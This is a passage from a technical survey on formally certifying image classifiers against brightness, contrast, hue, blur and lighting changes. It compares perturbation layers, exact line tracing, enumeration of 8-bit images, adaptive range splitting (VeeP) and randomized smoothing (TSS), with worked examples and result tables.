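These figures are weak evidence about colour, because a brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step and a change of 0.01 is less than three steps. The geometric part probably accounts for most of the difficulty.

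*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach by replacing each single line with several connected ones. In principle this suits colour changes well, because two connected lines can follow a clipped pixel's value exactly. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improves DeepG's bounds and runs the computation on graphics processors. Both papers apply their methods to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

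### Memory on full-sized photographs

A fully connected perturbation layer becomes impractical for large images. For hue, saturation or lightness, the layer maps one number per pixel to three colour values. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen calculate that this takes (h × w) × (h × w × 3) weights for an h by w image. A 32 by 32 image needs 3.1 million weights. A 224 by 224 image, the usual size for ImageNet, needs 7.55 billion, which take up over 60 GB.

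Nearly all of these weights are zero, because a pixel's new colour depends only on its own hue, saturation and lightness. Of the 50,176 weights leading to each output value, only one can be nonzero. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore use sparse layers, which store only the nonzero weights. About 150,000 weights remain, which take up 1.2 MB at 8 bytes each, plus space for their positions. This let them run the HSL changes on ImageNet classifiers with up to 600,000 neurons.

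### Blur and uneven lighting

The same construction works for other changes with few parameters. Brückner and Lomuscio apply it to blurring, sharpening and camera shake. Each replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. The kernel changes linearly with a parameter z, from leaving the image unchanged at z = 0 to applying the full effect at z = 1. For a diagonal camera shake over three pixels, the central pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and the other two have weight z/3 each.

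The changed image is then

(1 − z) × original + z × fully blurred copy,

which is a straight line in z, like a brightness change without clipping. The extra layer has one input and no ReLU neurons. A blur can't take a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1, but sharpening can. With their three-by-three sharpening kernel, a pixel at 0.9 whose four direct neighbours are at 0.5 would become 1.3. The linear layer has no clipping step, so for such pixels the certified set differs from what ordinary image software would produce.

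The one-dimensional input helped considerably. On ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 network with 11.7 million parameters, the verifier settled all 50 test images for every kernel and strength, either by proof or by counterexample. Average times ranged from about 75 seconds to 5 minutes per image. At full strength, the verifier proved robustness to a three-by-three box blur for 32 images and to a nine-by-nine one for 10. An earlier method, which gives each pixel an interval from the darkest to the lightest value nearby, certified none of the 50, even for the smallest kernel. However, that method has to cover a much larger set, because it treats all blurs of a given size at once. Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel size and the strength of the effect mattered much more than network size.

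Uneven lighting leads to a bias field, in which the brightness factor varies smoothly across the picture. If the factor at each position is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, Σ a_k p_k, a pixel value x becomes

x · Σ a_k p_k = Σ a_k (x · p_k).

The photograph and the patterns are constants, so this is again a linear layer, with the weights a_k as its inputs. Brückner and Lomuscio credit Henriksen and colleagues (2021) with verifying bias fields through added layers. Splitting works less well here than it does for a single hue angle, because halving each range once for the 16 inputs of the Cifar Bias Field problems produces 65,536 parts.

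Even if a change is easy to encode, a verifier may not be able to prove that the network is robust to it. According to Brückner and Lomuscio, the 2021 system DeepCert encoded contrast, haze and blur, but its developers verified only haze and relied on testing for the other two.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has tried to make the classifier itself easier to verify, for instance by pruning, which removes neurons from the network so that verification needs fewer approximations. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2023) reports that pruning raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 8.2% after standard training and up to 24.5% after adversarial training.

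Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, adapt this idea to brightness and contrast. During training they apply small random changes to each image, measure how much each neuron's output shifts and varies, and gradually remove the groups of neurons they judge least stable. Their networks locate 24 points on pictures of aircraft instead of assigning a class. A proof succeeds if no point moves by more than one pixel.

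| Share removed | Brightness ±2/255 | Brightness ±5/255 | Contrast ±1% | Contrast ±2% | Contrast ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 97.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.2% |

The table doesn't support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that pruning consistently improves certification. Removing 10% or 30% of the neurons never beats the full network, and removing 20% helps in three columns, makes no difference in one and hurts in another. All the percentages are close to multiples of 1/154, which suggests that the test set had 154 pictures and that each gain was one or two pictures. The choice of neurons seems to matter. When Hu and colleagues removed a random 20% instead, the share of proofs for the 5% contrast change was 92.9% rather than 96.8%.

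Speed is a better argument for pruning. Verifying a larger network took much longer without pruning, although the unpruned network located more points correctly. The brightness changes are small, below the common L-infinity radius of 8/255.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends linear pixel bounds from single images to machines that steer by camera. It bounds each pixel by linear functions of the machine's state, such as the angle of a robot arm, then passes these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to find every state the machine could reach next. Separate parts of the scene can move differently. The paper's definition of an image change includes a brightness and a contrast parameter, but the paper works out only the spatial part. Adding brightness, contrast or both would mean carrying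 one or two more parameters through each time step.

Some current tools can also describe a colour change directly, without an added layer. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present the latest version of a verifier that represents sets of images as

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m,

where c is a fixed image, the v_i are directions in which it can change, and linear constraints limit the numbers α_i. A brightness range needs one direction, an image with 1 everywhere, and a contrast range needs the photograph itself as a second. Before clipping, this describes the set exactly. A hue range would need a separate set for each straight stretch of the path, or an approximation that covers several. The additions in NNV3 concern other matters, among them video, graph-structured data and small errors in a network's weights.

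## How to check every value of the parameter

A colour change has only one or two parameters, so a program can test many values without a verifier. For brightness changes up to 0.4, it could run the network at b = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, 41 times in all. Such a grid search is a good attack, but it cannot prove that the classifier is correct for every real value of the parameter, because the classifier may fail between two grid points. Mohapatra and colleagues make this argument about rotation. Even if a classifier is correct at 30 and 30.00009 degrees, which are neighbouring points in a grid of a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees, it may be wrong at an angle between them.

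A handful of neurons can produce such an error. Suppose the margin depends on brightness as

margin(b) = 1 − max(0, 1.5 − 1000·|b − 0.1249|).

The margin is 1 at all 41 grid points but −0.5 at b = 0.1249. Trained networks can also change their output between sampled points. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In one region along a line of possible encounters, the network's output was "weak left" at every sampled point, but an exact calculation also found a stretch of "strong left".

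A grid becomes a proof if the slope of the margin has a known limit L, called a Lipschitz constant. Between two grid points a distance h apart, with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin is then at least

(m₁ + m₂)/2 − L·h/2.

In the example, L is 1000, so where the margin is 1 at both points, the spacing has to be below 0.002. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of bound on single pixel values when a camera moves, because the geometry gives a usable L. For a whole deep network, the upper bounds on L that are easy to compute are usually far too high, so the grid would have to be extremely fine.

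### Trying every 8-bit image

Rounding the changed image to 8 bits leaves a finite number of versions, so running the network on each one gives a complete proof. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a system called VeriVis.

A brightness change shifts every level by the same whole number of steps, from −255 to 255, which gives at most 511 images. Under a contrast change, the rounded value of a level changes only when the factor moves the level across the boundary between two output levels. With 255 levels above zero and 255 boundaries, this happens at no more than 65,025 factors, so there are at most about 65,000 different images. Neither limit depends on the size of the photograph.

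VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on commercial image-recognition services whose networks are secret. Pei and colleagues tested brightness shifts of up to 100 steps in either direction, which gives 200 changed images, and contrast factors from 0.5 to 2, for which they list up to 32,512 values. Checking one photograph on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier of the time, took 5 seconds for brightness and 225 seconds for contrast on a laptop with a graphics processor.

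Few photographs would have qualified for a certificate over such wide ranges. Across six ImageNet classifiers, with ten photographs for each test, the predicted class changed on average at 22 to 43 of the 200 brightness settings and at roughly 10% to 26% of the contrast settings. For five commercial services, it changed on average at 25 to 101 brightness settings.

On MobileNet, one of the networks, the failing brightness values followed no obvious pattern, so a program can't look for a single threshold and assume that every value below it is safe. An attack that followed the slope of the network's output missed most of the failures, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many as the attack did. This ratio exaggerates the attack's weakness for certification, because a single failing value rules out a certificate.

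The list of contrast factors to test has to match the software's rounding rule. Pei and colleagues use the fractions m/n, at which level n becomes exactly level m. Their list is complete for software that drops the decimals, but it misses some images if the software rounds to the nearest level. Starting from 1, the first two fractions on the list are 1 and 255/254, or about 1.0039. At a factor of 1.0022, level 254 rounds up to 255 while level 200 stays at 200. At 1 neither level changes, and at 1.0039 both rise by one. The list therefore misses the version of a photograph produced at 1.0022 if the photograph contains both levels. The remedy is to calculate the factors (k + ½)/n at which rounded values change, where k is a whole number, and to test one factor in each gap between them.

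Hue changes produce many more images, because pixels of different colours round to new values at different hue angles. A full turn of hue has six stretches. In each stretch, one colour channel moves across at most 255 levels, so a pixel changes at most 1,530 times over the full turn. A CIFAR-10 photograph can therefore have up to 1.6 million versions, and a 224 by 224 photograph up to 77 million. At the speed that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19, checking 77 million versions would take about six days.

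Enumeration also doesn't cover a classifier that receives the changed values before rounding. A computer can store only finitely many values of b, but there are about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, and trying them all on VGG-19 would take about twelve weeks.

### Following a line through the network

For unrounded images, an exact check is possible because a brightness change without clipping moves the image along a straight line. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so this line can be divided into segments on which every class score is linear. The margin subtracts the highest rival score, so within a segment it can't fall below the smaller of its values at the two ends. A program therefore only has to find the ends of these segments and check the margin there.

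Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds the breakpoints layer by layer. Computing weighted sums adds no breakpoints, but a ReLU neuron adds one where its weighted sum crosses zero. If the sum goes from Q at the start of a stretch to R at the end, the crossing lies at the fraction −Q/(R − Q) of the way along it. The algorithm then splits the stretch at these breakpoints and treats each piece separately in the next layer.

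As an example, let b run from 0 to 0.3 and suppose the first layer has two neurons:

p = max(0, 10b − 1)

q = max(0, 4 − 20b).

They switch at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The second layer has one neuron, r = max(0, p + q − 1.5), and the margin is r + 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the sum p + q − 1.5 falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so r switches off at 0.15. Between 0.2 and 0.3 the sum rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so r switches on again at 0.25.

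| b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All six margins are positive, which certifies every b from 0 to 0.3. Neurons in later layers can switch more than once, as the neuron r does, so the number of stretches grows with depth. For l layers of d ReLU neurons each, the number of stretches is at most on the order of d^l.

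In practice there are far fewer stretches. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted them along the lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs, the path an image follows as its contrast factor rises from 0 to 1. Three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 stretches. The algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer stretches than ordinary ones for the same change of input.

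Changes of hue, saturation and lightness bend the path, as does clipping. With the perturbation layer from the previous section in front of the classifier, the input is a single number, the parameter, and its range is a straight line even when the path of the pixels bends. The bends become additional breakpoints.

ExactLine handles only one parameter at a time. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mainly because of large max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small patch. Sotoudeh and Thakur also note that rounding errors can shift the breakpoints slightly, so the result is not quite a strict proof.

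### Why one pass is too ambitious

Bound propagation covers a whole range of parameter values in one pass, so it doesn't need to list the stretches. However, according to the theorem of Mohapatra and colleagues from the previous section, the pass must also certify every weighted average of the changed images. The set of all these averages is called the convex hull.

The proof relies on the bounds being linear. At the end of the pass, the verifier has a linear function of the pixel values that lies below the margin and is positive on every image in the set. At the average of two of these images, the function equals the average of its two values, so it is positive there too. It also lies below the margin there, because the verifier's bounds on each neuron still hold. In the first layer, each weighted sum at the average image lies between its values at the two original images, so it stays within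 the interval for which the bounds on that neuron are valid. The same argument applies to the next layer.

For an unclipped brightness change, the theorem adds no images to certify, because every average of two brightness shifts in the range is another brightness shift in the range. For a hue change, the pass must also certify a greyscale photograph, because that is the average of a photograph and a copy with its hue rotated by 180 degrees.

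A full turn of hue also includes other greys. Shifts of 120 and 240 degrees cycle a pixel's three values through the colour channels, so averaging these two versions with the original gives a pixel whose channels all equal (R + G + B)/3. For the orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), this is 0.467, whereas averaging the pixel with its 180-degree version gives 0.5.

Narrower ranges include paler versions of the photograph. Averaging the two ends of a 120-degree range leaves every pixel with exactly half its original chroma. With a 60-degree range, each pixel keeps at least three quarters. A classifier that depends on strong colours may therefore pass when a 180-degree range is checked in 60-degree parts, but fail when it is checked in a single run.

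Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two rotated pictures of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good classifier should label the average an 8, in which case no single pass can certify both pictures as a 3.

### Dividing the range

Splitting the range removes most of these averages. The smallest margin over the whole range is the smallest of the minima over the parts, so certifying every part certifies the whole range. Smaller parts also give tighter bounds, because fewer neurons switch within each one. Splitting therefore also helps with brightness, where the averages are harmless but a wide range leaves many neurons undecided.

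The simplest method, uniform splitting, divides the range into equal parts, so the hardest stretch determines the size of all of them. Suppose a verifier has to certify brightness changes from 0 to 0.2, and can handle parts up to 0.03 wide below 0.175 but only parts up to 0.005 wide above it. Uniform splitting then needs 40 runs, most of them on parts much smaller than necessary.

Branch and bound tries the whole range first and halves every part that fails. In this example it fails on the whole range, both halves and all four quarters. It succeeds on seven of the eight parts of width 0.025, and the last part needs three more rounds of halving. In total, 14 of the 29 runs fail. If the right widths were known in advance, 11 runs would be enough.

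Mohapatra and colleagues also propose a version of splitting that needs less computation. It computes each neuron's limits separately for every part, merges them into one interval per neuron, then makes a single pass with the merged intervals. This sharpens the bounds, but the pass still has to certify the averages over the whole range. In a test on ten MNIST digits with rotation ranges 3 degrees wide, ten such parts certified nothing, while twenty certified 30 degrees on average. For hue, saturation and lightness, they used ordinary splitting and found that a few parts were enough on their small networks.

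### Predicting the next part

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built VeeP for deeper networks, where a range may have to be split into many parts. VeeP starts from the original image and extends the certified range one part at a time. It chooses the width δ of each new part from the results of earlier ones, using two quantities that it treats as functions of δ.

The first is the verifier's speed, the width it certifies divided by the time it needs. Wider parts cover more ground, but on large networks the time grows roughly exponentially with the width. VeeP therefore models speed as

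V(δ) = a·δ·e^(−k·δ).

The second is the remaining margin, the lower bound that the verifier can prove for the part. VeeP models it as

S(δ) = p + q·e^(g·δ),

which starts at the true margin of the current image and usually falls faster and faster. The next part should have the width that makes V as large as possible while S stays positive. Without the condition on S, the best width is 1/k. If S(δ) = 3 − e^(100δ), for example, the bound reaches zero at δ = 0.011. With k = 200, VeeP would choose the fastest width, 0.005. With k = 50, the fastest width would be 0.02, which is too wide to certify, so VeeP would choose a value just below 0.011.

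Fitting the curve for S takes three measurements, and the curve for V takes two. One of the measurements for S doesn't need the verifier, because running the network on the current image gives the margin at width zero. The other measurements come from the two previous parts, with S moved up or down to match the current image. If a smaller width has recently failed, VeeP reduces its prediction. A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove every part.

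Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give an example in which VeeP tries to certify AlexNetTiny, a network with 444,000 neurons, on one ImageNet photograph for every brightness increase from 0 to 0.2. VeeP has no earlier results, so it begins with two preset widths, 0.0001 and 0.001. The verifier proves both parts, which extends the certified range to 0.0011. VeeP then fits the two curves and predicts a width of 0.0028. The verifier proves this part too, and the range reaches 0.0039. VeeP drops the oldest measurement, predicts again and continues up to 0.2. If every remaining part were 0.0028 wide, there would be about 70 of them.

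That width is less than one 8-bit step (about 0.0039). If the program rounded the image after the change, there would be only 51 brighter versions up to 0.2, and running the network on all of them would take seconds at most. VeeP's brightness runs on this network averaged 69 minutes. The longer calculation is worthwhile only if the classifier receives unrounded values or if other small errors must also be covered.

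VeeP stops when it reaches the target or when a part of width 0.00001 fails verification. In the second case, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen assume that the part contains a misclassified image, but the verifier may have been too imprecise to certify it. The certificate up to that point is still valid.

### Results from 2022

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three ways of splitting with the same verifier and perturbation layers. For each photograph, the target was the smallest change that fooled the classifier in a grid search. Most runs used one GPU and had a 90-minute limit.

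On average, over 14 combinations of network and colour change with 50 images each, VeeP certified 96% of the target range in 29 minutes. Branch and bound certified 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting certified 73% in 62 minutes. These averages include several easy cases in which all three methods certified nearly 100%. The differences are larger on ImageNet.

| Network and change | Target | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform |
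|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 0.42 | 100%, 8 min | 100%, 32 min | 89%, 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 3.36 | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
| ImageNet, brightness | 0.22 | 95%, 69 min | 59%, 88 min | 59%, 83 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 0.99 | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, saturation | 0.39 | 97%, 28 min | 79%, 69 min | 71%, 75 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 0.16 | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |

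VeeP's worst result was for hue on ImageNet, where it certified about 46 degrees of a target of about 59. For lightness, branch and bound spent most of its time on parts of the range that were too wide to certify. It covered only about a sixth of the target, less than even uniform splitting did. On the full AlexNet, with eight graphics processors, three hours and ten images, branch and bound certified 3% of the lightness range and VeeP certified 93%.

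Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than branch and bound and 10.2 times faster than uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method that always knew the best next width, so better predictions could have made it only slightly faster. A large speedup would have required a faster or tighter verifier. The times themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

### Two parameters

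When brightness and contrast vary together, the range is a rectangle, and the number of parts for brightness is multiplied by the number for contrast. In another example, VeeP certifies an MNIST digit for both parameters up to 0.08. The first part is a square with sides of 0.018. At that size, brightness alone would need 5 parts and the rectangle would need 25. VeeP always uses squares because predicting a separate width for each parameter would be more complicated. It works through brightness first and then adds rows for contrast.

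| Network | Brightness alone | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% in 0.5 min | 99% in 26 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100% in 1.9 min | 94% in 55 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 100% in 7.9 min | 96% in 73 min, with eight processors |

With the second parameter, the CIFAR-10 runs took about 74 times as much processor time, even though the target was smaller, at 0.30 in each parameter instead of 0.42. The other methods did much worse on that problem, with 49% for branch and bound and 30% for uniform splitting.

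Enumeration also takes much longer when brightness and contrast change together. VeriVis would have to check 6.5 million combinations of 200 brightness shifts and 32,512 contrast factors if the software rounds after each change. On VGG-19, this would take over 12 hours per photograph, compared with about 4 minutes for contrast alone.

Mapping which combinations of ranges are safe does not require a verifier run for every combination. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* describes such a map for an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLU neurons. The map covers 30 combinations of brightness changes of up to 0.5 and independent noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. A certificate for one combination covers all combinations with smaller ranges, and a counterexample for one rules out all larger ones. The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations is therefore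 a staircase. With m settings per parameter, following the staircase takes a number of verifier runs proportional to m instead of m².

This shortcut made 59% of the runs unnecessary. It works because the ranges are nested, and it wouldn't work for single brightness values, which can fail in any order. The remaining runs were still slow. The complete verifier had a limit of 80 hours per image, and 48 of the 1,145 images exceeded it. When contrast was the only parameter, every run finished.

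### Splitting in current verifiers

The strongest general verifiers now include branch and bound over the input range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, computes bounds for many parts at the same time. Failed attempts on wide parts should therefore add less waiting time than when parts are tried one after another. The comparison with VeeP used a different verifier, so VeeP's 4.4-fold advantage may not hold against alpha-beta-CROWN.

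With two parameters, the tool must also select which one to split. Its simplest rule is to halve the longer side of the rectangle. For colour, the result depends on the units. Hue runs from 0 to 6 and saturation from 0 to 1, so the rule would keep halving the hue range even where saturation caused the difficulty. The tool offers other rules because the choice can greatly affect how much the bounds improve.

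*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reduces the work further by using the bounds from failed attempts. Suppose a pass over brightness changes b from 0 to 0.1 proves only that the margin is at least 0.3 − 4b. The attempt fails because this bound is negative at 0.1. But the bound is positive for every b below 0.075, so only the last quarter of the range still needs checking. Ordinary branch and bound would halve the range and verify the first half again.

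Wide ranges need splitting even with recent, tighter bounds on the pixels. Durand and colleagues certified 76% of the MNIST images they tested against a camera turning sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. They call splitting the range the usual remedy. Colour changes should need fewer parts for a range that looks equally large to a person, because camera movement changes pixel values much less regularly than a shift of brightness or hue does.

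## Certifying by a vote over random colour changes

VeeP could need more than an hour to certify a range of brightness for one ImageNet photograph. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on randomly changed copies of the image, so a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't make the proof harder. The usual version adds independent noise to every pixel. The version for colour changes draws a random parameter, such as an amount of brightness, and applies the same change to the whole image.

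### A vote over brightness shifts

Suppose a program draws a new brightness shift b before each run of the network and adds it to every pixel value in a photograph of a frog. The shift comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Let p be the probability that the network outputs "frog" for a random b.

If someone brightens the photograph by t beforehand, the network receives x + t + b. Each image is still the original with its brightness shifted, but the total shift, t + b, is now centred on t instead of 0. "Frog" keeps its majority if the total shifts for which the network outputs "frog" still have a combined probability above one half.

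In the worst case, the network is right for every total shift up to some limit and wrong for every shift beyond it. Moving the centre towards the limit then loses correct answers as fast as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, proves that no other pattern of right and wrong answers is worse. The limit lies at σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. The majority survives while the centre stays below the limit, and the same holds for darkening, so the certificate covers every t with

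|t| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified range is 0.93. To certify shifts up to 0.4 at this noise level, p only has to exceed 0.84.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, because the noise has one dimension whatever the size of the image. The certified range does depend on the number of runs, because the program uses them to estimate p. Even if all of 100,000 runs return "frog", the lower bound on p is only 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified range to 3.8 times the noise level.

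### When two changes make one

The argument works because two brightness shifts in a row equal a single shift. Li and colleagues, who built the smoothing system TSS, call a transformation resolvable if applying it with parameter α and then with parameter β always equals applying it once with some parameter γ. For a fixed α, γ must also depend smoothly on β, and different values of β must give different values of γ. If γ is α + β, the transformation is additive and the formula above applies directly.

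TSS changes brightness and contrast with e^k (x + b). Applying this first with k₁ and b₁ and then with k₂ and b₂ gives

e^(k₂) · [e^(k₁) (x + b₁) + b₂] = e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂).

The combined parameters are k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂. Brightness alone is additive, since k₁ is then 0, and so is contrast alone, but the pair is not additive because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. For example, multiplying by 1.4 and then adding 0.14 gives 1.4x + 0.14, or 1.4 (x + 0.1), so the combined brightness parameter is 0.1. Adding 0.14 first and then multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.4 (x + 0.14), so the parameter is 0.14.

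### Brightness and contrast together

To certify both changes, TSS draws a random contrast change with noise level σ and a random brightness change with noise level τ. If someone has already changed the photograph's contrast by k and its brightness by b, the combination rule centres the total change on k and b, but it also turns the brightness noise level τ into e^(−k) τ. This noise gets narrower as the contrast increases, so the brightness formula no longer applies as it stands. Li and colleagues deal with the width and the centre in two separate lemmas.

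The first lemma gives the lowest value p̃ to which the winning probability can fall when only the width changes. Narrower noise concentrates on small shifts, so the worst network is one that fails in a band around 0. For wider noise, the worst network fails on large shifts in both directions. With Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable falls below z standard deviations, this gives

p̃ = 2 · [1 − Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))] for k > 0

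p̃ = 2 · Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 for k ≤ 0.

The second lemma moves the centre. It is the brightness formula in two dimensions, with each distance measured in noise levels:

√[(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k) τ))²] < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

If both noise levels are 0.4, the winning probability is 0.99 and the contrast factor is 1.4, then k = ln 1.4 ≈ 0.336. Φ⁻¹(0.505) is 0.01253, and multiplying it by 1.4 gives 0.01755, so p̃ is 0.986 and Φ⁻¹(p̃) is 2.197. The contrast change uses up 0.336/0.4 = 0.841 noise levels, which leaves √(2.197² − 0.841²) = 2.03 for brightness. The brightness noise level has shrunk to 0.4/1.4 = 0.286, so the certificate covers b up to 2.03 × 0.286 ≈ 0.58.

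In the notation (1 + c) x + b, the limiting change is 1.4 (x + 0.58) = 1.4x + 0.81, which raises contrast by 40% and brightness by 0.81. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 becomes 1.51, which no ordinary image file can hold. Clipping would set every value above 0.13 to 1, leaving the photograph almost entirely white.

A useful certificate covers a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness settings. Li and colleagues simplify the second lemma by using the smaller of τ and e^(−k) τ, so only the largest b at the two extreme values of k needs checking. For a contrast factor of 1/1.4, the first lemma lowers 0.99 to 0.934, and the simplified condition allows b up to 0.50, compared with 0.58 without the simplification. The certified rectangle therefore includes contrast factors from 1/1.4 to 1.4 and brightness shifts up to 0.50.

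Certifying brightness and contrast together requires a much clearer majority than certifying brightness alone. For brightness shifts up to 0.4 with contrast factors from 1/1.4 to 1.4, the winning class needs a probability of at least 98%, compared with 84% without the contrast change. If the contrast factor can fall to 0.6, a full 40% decrease, k has to run from −0.51 to 0.51 and the required probability rises to 99.9%.

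### Results from 2021

Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 images from each collection. They used 100,000 random copies per image and allowed an error probability of 0.1% per certificate. They trained the networks on randomly changed images and penalised answers that varied between copies of the same image. For CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer network, and for ImageNet they retrained an existing network, ResNet-50, for two passes through the data.

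| Images and change | Smoothed, unaltered images | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness 50% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness 40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet, brightness 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| MNIST, both 50% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, both 40% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
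| ImageNet, both 40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

The attacks in the table are adaptive, meaning they concentrate on the edges of the range or search step by step for the most harmful setting. The undefended networks label 98.6%, 88.6% and 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly, so smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. Computing a certificate on ImageNet with one graphics processor took an average of 45 seconds for brightness and 326 seconds for the pair.

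For brightness alone, certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so a better proof could barely raise it. For the pair, the gap is 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on ImageNet, as expected given that the two lemmas require a clear majority.

The vote is probably less important than the last column suggests, because the smoothed networks, unlike the undefended ones, were also trained on changed images. Muravev and Petiushko separated the two effects in a similar experiment with gamma correction by also testing a network that had the training but no vote. Its range under attack was nearly the same as the smoothed classifier's. Most of the rise from 9.6% therefore probably comes from the training, and the vote adds the proof.

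More noise widens the certified range for a given majority but also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, raising the noise level from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered certified accuracy for brightness from 70.2% to 67.6%. For contrast, the same increase raised certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 68.6%.

### A certificate for the vote

As with all randomized smoothing, the certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, which can give a different result. Suppose a network recognises the frog at every brightness except shifts between −0.001 and 0.001, where it classifies it as a lorry. With a noise level of 0.4, a random shift lands in this band 0.2% of the time, so p is 0.998 and the certified range is 1.15. Yet the network misclassifies the original photograph. A system that relies on the certificate therefore has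 to repeat the vote for every image it receives, instead of running the network once.

If each certificate has an error probability of 0.1%, 500 certificates could include 0.5 false ones on average. This risk comes from sampling the random copies, so using more copies can reduce it, but no finite number removes it. Bound propagation has no sampling risk, though rounding errors or faults in the program can still make a certificate false.

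### Clipping breaks the combination rule

TSS's formula has no clipping step, and its proof would fail with one. If brightening a photograph clips a pixel, a random shift back can't restore it. The random copies of the brightened photograph are then no longer brightness-shifted versions of the original, so the proof's argument about their overlap with the original's random copies doesn't apply.

If the program leaves its own random copies unclipped, the proof still holds for the outside changes in the certified set that don't push a value below 0 or above 1. Lowering the contrast by multiplication never does. A photograph whose values lie between 0.1 and 0.9 can also get lighter or darker by up to 0.1, but one that contains both pure black and pure white can't get lighter or darker without pushing a value out of range.

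Leaving out clipping also makes the problem much easier than it appears from the figures. Suppose a classifier first subtracts the image's mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation. TSS's formula, e^k (x + b), changes the mean from m to e^k (m + b) and multiplies the standard deviation by e^k. Both k and b cancel, so the network receives the same input as before. Except on a completely flat image, this classifier is robust to every brightness and contrast change in the formula without a vote or any statistics, and its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Real changes of brightness and contrast are hard because clipping and rounding remove detail.

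Unlike TSS, Semantify-NN includes clipping, which complicates the main comparison in the TSS paper. For MNIST, Li and colleagues report 97.6% for TSS with brightness and contrast each changed by up to 50%. They give Semantify-NN at most 74% for brightness up to 50% and contrast up to 5%. The two methods used different networks, and the 74% is calculated from the published average certified range. By Markov's inequality, the share of images certified up to 50% can't exceed that average divided by 50%. In an appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in clipping makes a one-to-one comparison difficult, and explain that they left clipping out to match the other methods. The figures therefore don't show which proof method is stronger.

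The same appendix suggests adding clipping to TSS by making the lower and upper clipping limits two more parameters. The program would then vote over random choices of all four. But this transformation doesn't satisfy the paper's definition of resolvable. Once an image has been clipped from below at 0.2, clipping it again at 0.1 or 0.15 has no effect, so different second parameters give the same combined parameter. The theorem for resolvable transformations therefore doesn't apply as it stands.

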